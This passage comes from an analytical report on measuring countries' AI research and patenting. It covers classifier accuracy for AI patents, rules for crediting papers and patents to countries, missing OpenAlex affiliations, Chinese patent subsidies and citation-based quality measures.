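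The number of disputed documents matters more for anyone using the data. The two versions disagreed on 55% of the 2.6 million documents that at least one of them labelled AI. In machine learning, they disagreed on 70%. In 42% of the machine-learning disagreements, one version was almost certain that the document belonged and the other almost certain that it did not. At the same 50% threshold, the updated version also labelled about 50% more documents as AI each year. Pairolero and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 86% for researchers who want a more realistic total.

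### How far the methods agree

Hötte and colleagues compared four of these methods on US patents granted from 1990 to 2019: keywords, citations to AI science, WIPO's search and the original USPTO classifier. Together the methods labelled about 732,000 patents as AI, but all four agreed on only 10,062 of them (1.37%). In 2019, the share of US patents counted as AI ranged from 3% to 17% depending on the method.

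The 1.37% agreement is low partly because the sets differ in size. The keyword set is 7.4% of the combined total, so agreement could not have exceeded 7.4% even if every other method had found all the keyword patents. But fewer than one in five keyword patents appear in all three other sets. Agreement between any two methods was also low. Hötte and colleagues divided the number of patents that both methods found by the number that at least one found, and the result was around 20% at most.

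| Method | Patents found, 1990–2019 | Growth, 2010–2019 | Share held by the four largest firms | Share from US applicants | Share with public research support, 2010–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 377% | 11.7% | 62% | 33% |
| Citations to AI science | 178,004 | 91% | 17.4% | 75% | 52% |
| WIPO codes and keywords | 158,652 | 302% | 16.2% | 65% | 28% |
| USPTO classifier | 595,047 | 107% | 17.7% | 72% | 22% |

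AI patenting nearly quintupled in the 2010s according to the keyword list but only about doubled according to the USPTO classifier. Average annual growth over the three decades was similar under all four methods, at 12% to 15%, so they differ mainly on when the growth came. The keyword list contains terms that became popular in the 2010s, so its count rises both when inventors do more machine learning and when they start using those terms for work they would once have described differently. Among the matches to its symbolic terms, "natural language processing" rose from 3.7% in the 1990s to 19% in the 2010s, while "pattern recognition" fell from 74% to 53%. The USPTO classifier includes much ordinary-looking software for planning and handling knowledge. Its set was already large by 2010, so new machine learning patents raised its total by a smaller percentage.

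The breadth of each method probably also explains the differences in how concentrated ownership is. The keyword set includes patents from makers of robots and machinery, such as Fanuc, Siemens and Honda, so its patents are spread over more firms. The USPTO set leans towards general computing, where IBM is very strong, and IBM holds 9% of its commercial patents, compared with 5% in the keyword set. Samsung is among the five largest owners under three methods, but when patents are identified by their citations to science, Apple is in the top ten and Samsung is not. IBM, Microsoft and Google rank near the top under every method, and no method shows a clear rise in concentration over the three decades.

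National shares also depend on the method. Japan has 14% or 15% of the patents under keywords and WIPO's search, but 8% to 10% under the other two methods. South Korea's share ranges from 2% to 4%. These are small shares of patents at an American office, which under-represents foreign inventors, but it is a serious problem for anyone measuring catch-up that the choice of method alone can double a country's share. The method also changes estimates of the government's role. Public research money supported about half of AI patents in the 2010s if they are defined as patents that cite AI science, and about a fifth if they are defined as patents the USPTO classifier identifies.

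### What the 2026 classifier's scores mean

In April 2026, Fang, Gu, Yan and Zhu published a classifier that seems to remove most of these errors. They took PatentSBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of patent text, and trained it further on the USPTO's seeds and anti-seeds. The classifier uses abstracts and claims, and has a separate version for each of the eight branches. Fang and colleagues report 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall, compared with 40.5% and 37.5% for the USPTO tool. Their introduction wrongly says that 40.5% precision means close to 60% of the labelled patents are truly AI, when it means about 40% are. They dropped evolutionary computation from their later analysis because their model had only 26 positive training examples for it and found none of the six positive examples in the test.

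The count of 15 correct labels out of 37 confirms the USPTO figures, but the two sets of scores come from different tests. The USPTO had examiners read 368 documents from outside the training sets. Fang and colleagues tested their model on seeds and anti-seeds that they had held back from training. Seeds are clear cases of AI, and the USPTO chose anti-seeds for being far from AI, so this second test contains few of the borderline patents that are hardest to label. Those patents are numerous, because nearly two thirds of the documents that the original USPTO tool labelled as AI came from a zone around the seeds, and the USPTO researchers had set that zone aside before drawing the anti-seeds.

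The USPTO's own tables show that seeds and anti-seeds are much easier to classify than the examiners' sample. Across the eight branches, its original models correctly identified 7,710 of 8,462 seeds (91.1%) and wrongly accepted 978 of 120,000 anti-seeds (0.8%). If the seeds and anti-seeds were mixed in the same proportions as in Fang and colleagues' test, those rates would give a precision of about 96.5%, whereas the same tool scored 40.5% on the examiners' sample. The comparison with Fang and colleagues favors the older tool, because it had trained on these documents, while they tested their model on documents it had not seen. Even so, most of the apparent gap between the classifiers may come from the difference between the tests.

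Precision also depends on how common AI is among the patents being sorted. The useful quantity here is the false-positive rate, the share of non-AI patents that a classifier wrongly labels as AI:

precision = (AI share × recall) / (AI share × recall + non-AI share × false-positive rate)

The same classifier has lower precision when AI patents make up a smaller share of the patents it sorts. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 patents and half are AI. With 91.3% recall, the classifier finds about 457 of the 500 AI patents. Its precision of 97.0% implies that it also labels about 14 of the 500 others as AI, a false-positive rate of 2.8%. If it then sorts 1,000 ordinary patents, of which 100 are AI, it finds 91 of them but also labels 2.8% of the other 900, or about 25 patents, as AI. Its precision falls to 91 out of 116, or about 78%.

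The actual test set was less imbalanced than that, with 492 positives among 2,465 items (20%). The reported scores imply that the classifier labelled 463 items as AI and was right about 449 of them. The other 14 were false positives, about 0.7% of the 1,973 negatives. At that rate, precision would still be about 93% in a set where one patent in ten is AI.

Precision could be lower for two reasons. First, a patent counts as AI if any of the seven remaining models accepts it, and the models' false-positive rates add up to about 5%. If no two models made the same mistake, and none of the wrongly accepted patents were AI of any kind, precision would be about 66% where a tenth of patents are AI. It is probably higher, since some patents that one model wrongly accepts will be AI of another kind. Second, the 0.7% figure is for obvious non-AI patents, and the classifier would presumably mislabel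 borderline ones more often.

False positives inflate AI patent counts most, in proportion, in countries where few patents are AI. Suppose two countries have 10,000 patents each, of which 2,000 are AI in the leader and 100 in the follower. With 91.3% recall and a 0.7% false-positive rate, the classifier would report about 1,880 AI patents in the leader and 160 in the follower, 70 of them false. The leader has 20 times as many AI patents, but the classifier would find fewer than 12 times as many, making the follower look closer to the frontier than it is. For the same reason, a classifier tends to exaggerate AI patenting in early years, when AI patents were rare, and so to understate growth.

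The labels used for training and testing also contain errors. When examiners checked samples of the original training sets, they judged 17 of 216 seeds not to be AI and 16 of 216 anti-seeds to be AI, so a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would still misclassify about one document in thirteen. *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, a paper from the University of Maryland, documents substantial limits in the widely used methods and uses CPC codes to clean up the training labels. Its procedure borrows from positive-unlabelled learning, in which a model starts from known positive examples and treats everything else as unknown, whereas the USPTO treated its anti-seeds as negative. Models trained on the cleaned data did substantially better than existing methods, including the USPTO's.

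### Using the classifier on Chinese patents

Fang and colleagues applied their classifier to 5.4 million Chinese patents granted from 2010 to 2023 and labelled 651,630 of them as AI. They had trained it only on US patent documents, so they ran two main checks to see whether it also worked on Chinese ones. The language difference was manageable because the Chinese records include abstracts and claims in standardised English.

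In one check, Fang and colleagues calculated how often one group of patents cites another, relative to chance. If 30% of a group's outside citations go to patents that make up 5% of all outside patents, the ratio is 6. A ratio of 1 means no special connection. Within the United States they averaged the ratios in the two directions, but for China they used only Chinese patents' citations to American ones. In every branch, Chinese patents that the classifier labelled AI had much stronger links to US AI patents than other Chinese patents had, and weaker links to US non-AI patents. In machine learning, speech and natural language processing, the difference was severalfold.

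The other check compared vocabulary. The researchers gave less weight to words common in non-AI patents, then measured how much each Chinese group's vocabulary overlapped with that of US AI patents. The overlap was again much greater for Chinese patents labelled AI.

Both results suggest that the classifier's labels for Chinese patents are better than random. But they compare averages of large groups, which don't show how often the labels are wrong. If a third of the Chinese patents labelled AI were not AI, the other two thirds would still cite American AI patents far more often than ordinary Chinese patents do, so the check would succeed. The check also gives no estimate of recall, because the Chinese AI patents that the classifier missed would be a small part of the non-AI group and would barely change its average.

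The vocabulary check is weaker than the citation check because it is partly circular. The classifier sorts patents by their text, so the patents it selects are bound to use words like those in its American examples. The citation check avoids this problem because the classifier does not use citations. Fang and colleagues also show that the classifier gave clearly different probabilities to the Chinese patents it accepted and those it rejected. That difference measures the classifier's confidence, which does not guarantee accuracy, since the two USPTO versions were often almost certain of opposite answers.

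A comparison between countries depends most on whether the classifier's error rates are the same in both. Suppose 10% of patents are truly AI in each country and recall is 91.3% in each, but the false-positive rate is 1% for American patents and 3% for Chinese ones, perhaps because translated abstracts use more generic language. The measured AI share would be 10.0% in the United States and 11.8% in China, and the classifier would have created the entire gap. Chinese-speaking examiners could test for this directly by labeling a random sample of Chinese patents, as American examiners did for the 368 US documents. Without such a sample, the finding that China now grants more AI patents a year than the United States is safer than any precise ratio between them, because the 2023 gap is nearly fourfold.

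Most other countries have no classifier of this kind. The USPTO's dataset covers only American documents, so it would include the Brazilian company's crop-disease system, which was also filed in the United States, but not an invention that a Kenyan firm filed only in Kenya. Extending the models to other countries requires a lot of computing and the text of the claims. PATSTAT, the worldwide database, has titles and abstracts, and Pairolero and colleagues propose testing models that use only those.

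For now, worldwide counts often rely on codes and keywords, which analysts can search for in any patent office's records. One such search, from Georgetown's CSET, which the AI Index has used, found just over 10,000 granted AI patents and about 65,000 applications published worldwide in 2020, while the original USPTO classifier, at a threshold that balances precision and recall, found nearly 150,000 documents in the United States alone. Some of that gap may exist because the CSET figures come from a study published in 2020, before all the year's data were in. The rest comes from differences in what the two methods count as AI.

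## To which country does a paper or patent belong?

After identifying a paper or patent as AI, an analyst still has to assign it to a country. Papers are usually assigned by affiliation, which is the university, company or institute that each author names as an employer. Nationality doesn't matter, so a Nigerian researcher at a Canadian university adds to Canada's total.

### Dividing the credit for a paper

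Suppose a paper has six authors: four work in the United States, one in China and one in France. Whole counting gives each country one paper. Fractional counting divides a single credit among the authors, so the United States gets 4/6 and China and France get 1/6 each, as OECD.AI's *OpenAlex* note explains with the same example. Some analysts instead divide the credit equally among the countries, giving each a third.

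Stanford HAI's AI Index and the CSET series in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) both use whole counting. OECD.AI offers fractional counts for its OpenAlex series and for the series described in *Elsevier (Scopus) data*.

Whole counting favours countries whose researchers mostly work in foreign teams. Suppose 20 AI papers have only Rwandan authors and another 80 each have one Rwandan among five authors. Rwanda's whole count is 100, but its fractional count is 20 + 80 × 1/5, or 36. The whole count shows how often Rwandans take part in AI research, which matters for absorptive capacity because even a junior partner learns how the work was done. The fractional count better measures Rwanda's contribution to the world's AI research, so it suits the study of catch-up in AI. If the whole count rises while the fractional count stays flat, Rwandans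 are probably joining more foreign projects without doing more research overall.

Some authors have jobs in two countries. *Convergence and Inequality in Research Globalization* (Mishra and Wang, 2021) measured research in 218 countries and regions with Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that OpenAlex later replaced. It gave full credit for a paper to every country listed in the authors' affiliations. If the French author in the example also had a post in Senegal, Senegal would gain one paper, as many as the United States with its four authors. Hung warns that under fractional counting, the result depends on how OpenAlex records the two posts. Joint appointments therefore tend to inflate the totals of developing economies whose universities give part-time posts to scholars working mainly abroad.

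Microsoft Academic Graph credited a multinational company's papers to the country of the company's headquarters, so work from Microsoft's laboratories in Asia, India and Cambridge counted as American. A paper by Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and a Beijing university would have looked like a collaboration between the United States and China. This rule makes some sense for analysts studying which country's companies control AI research, but it misleads those who want to know where the skilled people are, and it undercounts research in countries such as India that host foreign laboratories. OpenAlex now matches affiliations to a public registry of research organisations, so the country it credits depends on whether the registry lists a laboratory separately and whether the match succeeds.

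### Papers without a country

Missing affiliations distort national shares far more than any of these rules does. The AI Index could not assign 39.3% of 2024's AI papers to any country. Across all years, OECD.AI has affiliations for only about 51% of the AI papers in OpenAlex.

The AI Index counts papers it cannot assign to a country as "unknown" and keeps them in its total, which lowers every country's share. It credits China with 17.76% of AI papers in 2024, but that figure could change greatly depending on which countries the unknown papers came from.

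| Assumption about the unplaced papers | China's share of AI papers in 2024 |
|---|---|
| None are Chinese | 17.8% |
| China has the same share of them as of the placed papers | 29.2% (17.76 ÷ 60.75) |
| All are Chinese | 57.0% (17.76 + 39.25) |

The first and last rows are the logical limits if each unplaced paper would add one credit to one country's total. Both are implausible, but the data alone cannot rule them out.

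Most of the gap between the AI Index figure and Hung's figure of nearly 36% for 2025 disappears when both are limited to the same year and to papers with a known country. Hung's shares already exclude papers without a known country, and Hung's figure for 2024 is 33.1%. Excluding those papers from the AI Index gives 29.2% for 2024, so the difference shrinks from 18 percentage points to 4.

Several other differences could explain the remaining 4 points. Hung and the AI Index define AI differently. Hung also uses fractional counts and includes papers in any language, while the AI Index uses whole counts and includes only English-language papers. The two may have used versions of OpenAlex from different dates. No study has varied these choices one at a time to measure how much each matters.

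The middle estimate of 29.2% would be right if affiliations went missing equally often in every country. However, *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of OpenAlex's 2022 data, which found that more than 60% of articles lacked information on institutions and that this left Chinese institutions especially under-represented. If the same is true of recent AI papers, China's real share is above 29%. Chinese authors would need to have written about 39% of the unplaced papers for the AI Index to match Hung's 33.1%.

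Missing affiliations can also create false trends. The previous edition of the index gave China 23.2% of AI papers in 2023, according to the trade publication R&D World. The next edition's figure for 2024 was almost a quarter lower, but in Hung's figures China's share rose from 29.6% to 33.1% over the same period. The US share of papers in the AI Index also fell by 3 points in 2024, to 7.3%, although the US share of citations barely moved. Stanford HAI thinks changes in OpenAlex's records probably caused the jump in unplaced papers.

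Close rankings are unreliable for the same reason. The AI Index puts India just ahead of the United States in 2024, at 7.6%, while Hung puts the United States ahead in 2025, by 12.0% to 9.8%. When nearly two papers in five have no country, a lead of a fraction of a point is not evidence that India has overtaken the United States.

### Why affiliations go missing

Many affiliations went missing because publishers did not share them. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined 13.5 million journal articles, in all fields, from 25 publishers. In the September 2025 version of OpenAlex, 95% of articles from 2023 had institution data, but only 61% of those from 2025 did. Jahn points out that Elsevier and Springer Nature do not send affiliations to Crossref, the registry that supplies much of OpenAlex's data, while Wiley does. Technical problems seem to have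 caused further losses when OpenAlex moved to a new system, Walden, in November 2025. In that version, only 6.3% of Elsevier's 2025 articles had an institution. A country's recent share may therefore depend partly on which publishers its researchers use.

OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that the organisation restored links to institutions for about 20 million works early in 2026, but missing country codes were still on its list of things to fix. Repeating the calculation of China's share with newer data may therefore give a different answer.

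Missing affiliations may affect AI more than other fields, because conference papers and preprints each make up about a quarter of its publications. *Works not affiliated to university* (Schubert, 2025), a post on an OpenAlex forum, compared OpenAlex with Stockholm University's own list of about 48,000 publications. OpenAlex included 8,000 of them without crediting the university, and about half of those had no affiliations at all. The gaps seemed more common outside journals. One university's list is weak evidence, but Stockholm is in a rich country with good records, so the gaps may be larger elsewhere.

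### What the databases miss

A country's paper count depends on which papers the database includes, and OpenAlex's coverage of China has changed abruptly. Zheng and colleagues counted papers labelled as English in all fields. In OpenAlex, China's output grew to match America's by 2011 and then fell sharply until 2016, while in Scopus and Web of Science it grew steadily. The cause was CNKI, China's largest bibliographic database, which supplied 60–70% of OpenAlex's Chinese papers from 2003 to 2011 and almost none by 2016. The rise and fall disappeared when the researchers removed CNKI's papers.

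The same change probably explains part of a dip in Hung's figures, where China's share of AI papers falls from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015. Hung treats the dip as a real decline. Zheng and colleagues did not look at AI separately, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the dates match closely. Measuring China's progress from 2015 will exaggerate it, because the starting figure is too low.

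According to another study that Zheng and colleagues summarise, OpenAlex covers African research more fully than Scopus or Web of Science but has weaker information on African institutions, so it finds more African papers without crediting all of them to African countries. Such omissions can greatly change a small share. The AI Index assigns 0.83% of AI papers in 2024 to sub-Saharan Africa and 37.3% to no region. If 5% of the unassigned papers came from sub-Saharan Africa, its share would be 2.7%, more than three times as high.

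Rich countries lose papers too, but perhaps not many. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, compared how the two databases covered papers from 200 German institutions in leading journals that both included almost equally. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus, but the two ranked the institutions in nearly the same order. The sample favoured OpenAlex, since large German universities and prestigious journals tend to have good records, so a small university in a poorer country would probably lose more. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* (2026) supports this guess, although it concerns reference lists rather than affiliations. It found that gaps were more common in papers from poorer countries, which also means that OpenAlex misses some of the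 citations those papers make.

Mishra and Wang restricted their study to English-language research and warn that this undercounts countries including Japan, Russia, Brazil and China. CSET's series includes Chinese-language papers, which corrects the undercount only for China. An English-only count from OpenAlex can also include papers that few foreigners can read, because OpenAlex identifies a paper's language from its title and abstract, so a paper in another language with an English abstract can count as English. Zheng and colleagues found many such papers from Indonesia, which ranks among the ten most productive countries in OpenAlex but not in other databases.

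Emigration may also reduce poorer countries' totals. When a paper lacks an affiliation, OpenAlex may infer one from its author's most recent publications. If a Ghanaian researcher wrote a paper in Accra and then moved to Toronto, OpenAlex could count the paper as Canadian.

### Inventors, owners and offices

A patent can be credited to a country in more ways than a paper can. Suppose engineers at an American company's laboratory in Bengaluru invent a way to run large neural networks on cheap phones. The parent company owns the invention and applies for patents in the United States, in India and at the European Patent Office.

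| Rule | Credit for the Bengaluru invention | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor's country | India | Are people in the country learning to invent? |
| Applicant's country | United States | Do the country's own companies control the technology? |
| Office of filing | One application each for the United States, India and the European office | Where do companies want protection? |

The inventor's country is usually the best choice for a study of absorptive capacity, because the engineers' skills stay in Bengaluru and may pass to local firms when the engineers change jobs. The applicant's country is better for judging whether a country's companies can compete at the frontier, since the owner decides who may use the invention and collects the profits.

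Ownership can be misleading, however, because companies often hold patents through subsidiaries in low-tax countries. The AI Index ranks Luxembourg second in the world for AI patents granted per head in 2024, with 12.3 per 100,000 people, ahead of China and the United States. That is only about 80 patents. Many multinational groups have holding companies in Luxembourg, so the ranking probably reflects corporate structure more than the work of engineers there.

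Counting patents by office is the riskiest way to measure a country's own inventiveness. Kenya's patent office receives applications from foreign companies that want to protect their products in Kenya, and a rise in those applications reflects interest in the market rather than Kenyan invention. Fang and colleagues' 2023 figures, which show a fourfold Chinese lead, compare grants by the Chinese and American offices. The American count therefore includes foreign inventions, and Hötte and colleagues' figures suggest that between a quarter and two fifths of AI patents at the American office have foreign applicants.

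The choice between whole and fractional counting matters much less for patents than for papers. In the AI Index, the national and regional figures for 2024 add up to only 0.7% more than the world total, so few AI patents are probably credited to more than one country. Missing addresses are a bigger problem. Some patent offices do not pass on inventors' countries, and analysts often substitute the country where the first application was filed. This usually works for small local firms, but it would count the Bengaluru invention as American.

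An analyst must also decide whether to count every invention or only those that someone tried to protect in more than one country. Inventors file mostly at home, so counting applications at any one office favours local applicants. International patent families, which contain applications in at least two countries, make comparisons fairer, because a company will seldom pay for foreign lawyers and translations unless it expects the invention to make money abroad. They are therefore useful for judging whether a country is approaching the technological frontier.

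Counting only international patent families understates invention in developing economies, though. A Kenyan firm may be unable to afford foreign applications, or may have little reason to file them because its crop-disease system is designed for farms found only in East Africa. Counting domestic filings would include its invention, but also many minor ones, and government subsidies for patenting can inflate the total. For a country in the early stages of catch-up, an analyst might look for growth in domestic filings by local inventors, followed by a rise in international families.

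### Why the latest years look low

Because of the 18-month delay before publication, most patent applications first filed after early June 2025 are still secret in December 2026, and a chart by priority year will show fewer than half of 2025's inventions. Our World in Data warns that the delay in its AI data is especially serious for patents. International families take longer to complete because an applicant using WIPO's scheme can usually wait 30 months from the priority date before pursuing patents in individual countries, so inventions from late 2024 may still gain foreign applications in 2027.

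Counting patents by grant year avoids the secrecy period, but examination often takes years, so grants in 2024 mostly reflect earlier inventions. Patent offices also work at different speeds, and a country can appear to surge because its examiners cleared a backlog.

Papers appear faster, but databases still add them late. In *Walden*, Haupka (2026) compared OpenAlex's September 2025 and February 2026 versions. The later version had almost the same number of journal articles for 2018 to 2021, but 1.7% more for 2022 and 2023 and 3.2% more for 2024. Some of the increase came from OpenAlex covering a wider range of sources. The number of records attributed to conferences fell by 42%, though some may have moved to other categories. This drop matters for AI because the field publishes so much at conferences. Hung's figures for 2025 are provisional because they use OECD.AI data from late 2025 and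 early 2026.

The databases also date papers differently. Lovakov and Sterligov note that OpenAlex generally uses the year a paper first appeared, often online, while Scopus uses the year of the journal issue. A paper that went online in December 2024 and appeared in a March 2025 issue is counted under 2024 in OpenAlex and 2025 in Scopus. As a result, a country's AI output will seem to take off slightly earlier in OpenAlex.

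A delay that affects every country equally lowers the counts but does not change the shares. Shares change when some countries' papers enter the database later than others', which is likely when those papers appear in journals that send their records irregularly. A developing economy whose researchers rely on such journals will seem to fall behind in the latest year and then recover in later updates. Analysts can reduce the problem by comparing figures recorded the same length of time after each year ended, such as 18 months, instead of comparing an early count for 2025 with a complete one for 2020.

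## Do more papers and patents mean more technological capability?

A country can publish more AI papers and win more AI patents without getting better at making or using technology. This can happen even when the papers and patents are classified accurately and credited fairly, because a worthless patent can have the same codes and the same inventor's address as a valuable one. So it matters why a count has risen. Economists have studied the reasons closely in China, where local governments paid companies to patent.

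### What inflates patent counts

Shanghai began subsidising patents in 1999, and by 2007 all but one of 30 provinces had similar schemes. Dang and Motohashi describe three kinds of payment in *Patent statistics*. Some governments covered the filing fee, some covered the examination fee, and some paid a reward for each granted patent, ranging from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet. Applicants could keep the money for filing and examination even if the patent office rejected their applications.

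Dang and Motohashi matched patent records with surveys of large and medium-sized industrial companies. They estimated that the subsidies raised a typical company's applications by 23% and its granted patents by 26%. Examiners did not filter out the extra applications, partly because the rewards encouraged applicants to narrow their claims. A claim to "a drone that photographs crops at dawn" is easier to get past an examiner than a claim to "a drone that photographs crops", but a rival can avoid it by photographing them at noon. The researchers measured narrowness by counting the nouns in each claim, since every added term limits what the patent covers. They could not use citations because the Chinese patent office did not record them at the time.

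Patent counts were still correlated with companies' research spending and financial results, so they remained informative despite the inflation. If subsidies had inflated China's AI patent grants by the same 26%, removing the excess would reduce its 2023 lead over the American patent office from nearly fourfold to about threefold. The inflation in AI could be larger or smaller, because the estimate comes from an earlier period and covers all technologies.

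Tax breaks can have a similar effect. InnoCom, China's largest subsidy programme for industrial innovation, cuts a company's income tax rate from 25% to 15% for three years. Since 2008, officials have scored applicants out of 100. Companies need 70 points to qualify and can get up to 30 for patents and software copyrights. One invention patent or six lesser patents earns the top grade, and companies may buy these patents from others.

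*Losses from Trade* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the officials' scores for one large city. Patents that were later cited or renewed had earned no more points than other patents, and officials treated bought patents the same as patents that companies had developed themselves. After 2008, companies patented faster, but their patents were renewed and cited less and added less to productivity. Sales of patents rose by 18%. Using an economic model, Wei and colleagues estimate the loss to society at 59% of the city's subsidy budget. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the scores are direct evidence that officials could count patents without being able to judge their quality.

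Other studies disagree about how far subsidies damage quality. *China's Patent Explosion and Its Quality Implications* concludes that linking subsidies and tax breaks to patents lowered average quality by several measures. Chen and Zhang (2018) found that subsidies increased only the number of design patents, which protect a product's appearance, while research spending increased patents of every kind. But *Could government lead the way?* (2021) found that schemes paying part of the cost of patenting helped improve quality, although the effect faded. The form of payment may explain much of the disagreement, because a company that pays part of the fee has less reason to patent a worthless idea than one that gets a reward or tax cut for doing so.

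Official targets create a similar temptation. According to China IPR, a website on Chinese intellectual property, a 2021 article in *Nature Biotechnology* found that Chinese patents filed near the end of the year later received fewer citations. This is what one would expect if organisations rushed out weak applications to meet annual quotas.

### What happened when China withdrew the subsidies

In January 2021, China's patent office announced that it would end subsidies for applications by that June and for grants by 2025, according to *China to Cancel All Patent Subsidies*, by the American law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner. Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022) adds that support was to fall by at least 25 percentage points a year. The deadline seems to have slipped in places, since the National Law Review's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026) quotes an official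 still promoting the "complete elimination" of local subsidies. The official also said that nine government departments had ruled out using patent numbers as the main criterion for judging staff, universities or companies.

Patent applications kept rising until at least 2024, according to the National Law Review. The subsidies may no longer have mattered much by then, or companies may have kept filing to get the InnoCom tax cut, which remained in place. Tighter examination had a clearer effect. The patent office pursued abusive filings and began to check whether utility models, a lesser kind of patent, were obviously unoriginal. Grants of utility models fell from 3.12 million in 2021 to 2.01 million in 2024, even though applications for them grew.

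Grants of full invention patents fell by 7% in 2025, from 1,044,777 to 971,930, according to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics*. The National Law Review's *Chinese Invention Patent Grants Down Almost 29% in First Half of 2025* (2025) reports that grants from January to June fell to 394,462. Subtracting the half-year figures from the annual totals shows that grants then rose by about 18% in the second half, compared with the same months of 2024. Changes in the pace of examination may therefore account for much of the early fall. These figures cover every technology, so they do not show how far the clean-up reduced AI patents.

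The office also investigates applications it calls irregular, such as several filings for what is obviously the same invention. China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property* (2025) reports 597,000 of these in 2024, down from 815,000 in 2021. Even after the crackdown, they made up about 10% of all filings.

### What foreign filings and renewal fees reveal

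Patent owners must pay renewal fees to keep a patent in force, and a sensible owner pays only if the patent seems worth more than the fee. Renewals are therefore evidence of how much owners value their patents. Dang and Motohashi cite one study that used renewals at the Chinese patent office to estimate that foreign applicants' patents were worth more than domestic applicants'. Another found that Chinese applicants at the European Patent Office let their patents lapse sooner than other applicants did.

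Renewals take years to observe, however, so nobody will know until the 2030s which AI patents from 2024 lasted ten years. AI also moves fast, and an owner may drop a patent on an invention that was important when new because a better method has replaced it. A large company can easily afford to renew weak patents, while a small Kenyan firm might have to abandon a good one.

International patent families give an earlier signal of how much the owner values the invention, which patents filed only at home lack. But governments can subsidise foreign filings too. The number of American patents granted to Chinese applicants had been growing by about 25% a year, and Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner expected that growth to slow once the subsidies ended. This suggests that the subsidies had produced some of those patents.

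China has tried to build these signals into its official targets. It aims for more than 22 "high-value" invention patents per 10,000 people by 2030, up from 16.8 in June 2026. According to the National Law Review's *CNIPA July 2026 Press Conference* (2026), a patent qualifies if it has an overseas family, has lasted more than ten years, has won a national prize, or belongs to a strategic emerging industry such as next-generation information technology. Patents in strategic industries make up over 70% of the total. An AI patent could probably qualify by its subject, without any evidence of value, so the indicator could rise just because companies move into AI.

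Other evidence suggests that much of the Chinese growth is real. Fang and colleagues found that investors value Chinese AI patents more than Chinese patents in other fields, though less on average than American ones. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links patents to scientific papers that use the same technical phrases, and finds that the new science behind Chinese patents increasingly originates in China. The result holds when only papers from frequently cited journals are included. Shared phrases do not prove that an inventor used a particular paper, but a subsidy for filing patents would not by itself produce the science those patents draw on.

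### What inflates paper counts

Payment by results also distorts paper counts. *Does Monetary Support Increase Citation Impact of Scholarly Papers?* (2019) reviews earlier studies and reports some evidence that subsidies increase the number of papers more than they increase citations. In a small study at the University of Cape Town, carried out after performance-based funding began, higher output was associated with fewer citations.

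AI itself may weaken the signal further. A researcher who uses it to write papers could publish more without understanding the subject any better.

More papers would not necessarily mean worse research, because AI systems can now prove results that people could not. A paper count could therefore still be a fair measure of new knowledge but become a poor measure of what a country's researchers know. This matters for catch-up because absorptive capacity depends on people who understand a field well enough to use other people's discoveries, so a paper that its authors cannot explain does not add to that capacity.

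Stanford HAI's worldwide count of AI papers grew by only 6.3% in 2024, so it shows no surge before 2025. If AI assistance spreads evenly, it will raise every country's output and leave shares unchanged. But it may help most in countries where researchers struggle to write in English. Those countries' shares of English-language papers could then rise even if they do no more research than before.

### What citations add for papers

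Analysts often use citations to separate important papers from trivial ones. The simplest measure is the total number of citations a country's papers receive. In Stanford HAI's AI Index, China has 20.6% of AI citations for 2024, Europe 19.5% and the United States 12.6%.

Mishra and Wang describe several weaknesses of citation totals. A paper can take seven to ten years to receive the citations it deserves, so totals are a poor guide to recent change. Researchers cite far more in some fields than in others. A citation from a weak paper also counts as much as one from a leading paper, so groups of authors can inflate their scores by agreeing to cite one another.

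Large countries and regions also gain from citing themselves. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) gives figures for AI journal articles from 2014 to 2018.

| Region | Share of world AI journal citations | Part that came from the same region | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | 32% | 17 points | 15% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 31% | 15 points | 16% |
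| North America | 27% | 9 points | 18% |

East Asia leads on total citations, but the order reverses when only citations from outside each region count. The last column leaves out the judgement of every expert within the region, which penalises regions with large research communities, so it is not a fairer ranking. About 19% of citations had no known country, so small gaps mean little.

Field-weighted scores try to correct for differences between fields:

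field-weighted score = average citations to a country's papers / average citations to comparable papers worldwide

Each citation score is relative to papers of the same year, subject and type. The AI Index scales the scores so that AI papers worldwide average 1, so a score of 0.85 means 15% fewer citations than average. In the 2019 report, American authors received 40% more citations than the world average. European authors received about the average number, although Europe published the most papers.

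Mishra and Wang point out that an AI Index chart based on the same kind of score ranked the United States behind Georgia (the country), Hong Kong, Switzerland and Singapore. Qatar, Palestine, Israel and Belarus followed closely, ahead of countries in the European Union. Mishra and Wang say that this ranking contradicts the shared understanding of AI researchers and that their own data do not support it.

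The small number of papers is a likely cause. If a Georgian researcher is one of fifty authors of a famous paper, and Georgia receives full credit for it, the paper can greatly raise Georgia's average because the country has few other AI papers. The United States publishes so many papers that no single one changes its average much.

Mishra and Wang also identify a mathematical problem. The order of averaging and dividing changes the result. Suppose a country publishes two papers. One receives 8 citations in a specialty where the average is 2, and the other receives 20 in a specialty where the average is 40. Dividing each paper's citations by its specialty's average gives scores of 4 and 0.5, which average 2.25, more than twice the world average. Dividing total citations (28) by the total expected (42) gives 0.67, a third below the world average.

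Their alternative, called saliency, gives more weight to citations from influential papers and uses machine learning to predict a paper's standing five years ahead. Saliency would be harder for groups of obscure authors to manipulate, and it can rate new papers before they accumulate citations. But its predictions are opaque and learned from past citations, so it could undervalue work from countries that have only recently become important in a field.

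Another approach is to look only at the most-cited papers, where contributions to the frontier should be concentrated. Stanford HAI lists each year's top 100 AI papers and credits every country that took part.

| Year | Papers with US authors | Papers with Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|
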